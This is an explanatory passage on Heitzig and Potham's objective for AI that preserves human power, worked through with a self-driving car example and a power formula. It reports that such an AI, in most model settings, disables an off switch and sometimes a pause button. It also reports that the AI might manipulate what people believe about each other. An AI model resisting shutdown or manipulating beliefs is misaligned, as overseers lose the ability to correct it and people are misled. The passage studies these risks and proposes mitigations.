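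Another approach is for the AI not to guess which goal a person has. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI should increase people's power to reach a wide range of possible goals. In the 2026 version, C(s, g) is the probability that a person in state s reaches goal g, discounted for delay. Their power, measured in bits, is

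I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes between them, can reach any one of those outcomes with probability 0.5 and so has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. The measure therefore favours reliable options over numerous ones. For groups, another formula gives extra weight to the people with the least power.

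In the car example, this objective can favour the detour even if the AI doesn't know where the passenger wants to eat. Suppose the possible goals are the vegan meal, the doughnut and the noodles. On the short road, a passenger who wants the doughnut or the noodles has C = 1. One who wants the vegan meal has C = 0.3 if tempted and C = 1 if they resist temptation. On the detour, delays lower C to 0.9 for the vegan meal and 0.8 for the doughnut, while C stays at 1 for the noodles.

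| Model of the passenger | Power on the short road | Power on the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to doughnuts | 1.06 bits | 1.29 bits |
| Resists them | 1.58 bits | 1.29 bits |

The car takes the detour for the first passenger and the short road for the second, so it still needs to know how each passenger behaves when they have a given goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the planner. Heitzig and Potham's approach doesn't need the person's actual reward function, but it still needs the planner, and behaviour alone can't identify either one.

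Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model of the human combines habits with Boltzmann-style choice and fixed beliefs about what other people will do. It also assumes that people expect the AI to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out, which is almost the opposite of what the machine-optimistic human expects. They say they chose this assumption to give the AI a reason to make binding commitments, not for realism.

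Human limits restrain such an AI in some useful ways. With ζ = 2, it offers a person about e^β − 1 options, where β measures how reliably they choose. That is about six options at β = 2 and 19 at β = 3. It doesn't offer more because the person would then make too many mistakes.

The AI also asks for confirmation. In one example, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and discounts each step by a factor of 0.99. If the AI obeys the first order, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again when the answers differ, the chance rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly because of the added delay.

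Less reassuringly, for most settings of the model, the AI disables an off switch that would destroy it, because the person would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves a pause button working, but not if it expects people to press it too often or considers its own help too valuable. A car that overestimated its usefulness would therefore have a reason to disable the override. The centaur's rules forbid this, so a designer could combine them with a power objective.

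The AI might also manipulate what people believe. If two people would cooperate only if each expected the other to, the AI could gain by making both expect cooperation, whether or not that expectation was true at the time. Heitzig and Potham list this as a possible consequence and suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts.

There is little experimental evidence so far. In the 2025 work, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way without being given the person's goal, which was to reach a square behind the door. It learned this in all five training runs, but the test involved one simulated person in a small grid. The 2026 work is purely theoretical.

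Heitzig and Potham warn about "wishful thinking", in which the AI learns a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, especially of human behaviour. An AI that overestimates how well people cope would also overestimate their power. If the car's model wrongly predicted that its passenger would resist doughnuts, the car would score the short road at 1.58 bits instead of 1.06 and drive them past the shop.

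Refusing to guess goals also makes the AI less helpful to someone whose goal is obvious. If the tempted passenger really wants a doughnut today, the car still chooses the detour unless they tell it otherwise. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually gives more weight to the goals a person seems to have. That would help a passenger with settled habits, but the car would again have to work out whether someone who always stops for doughnuts really wants them.
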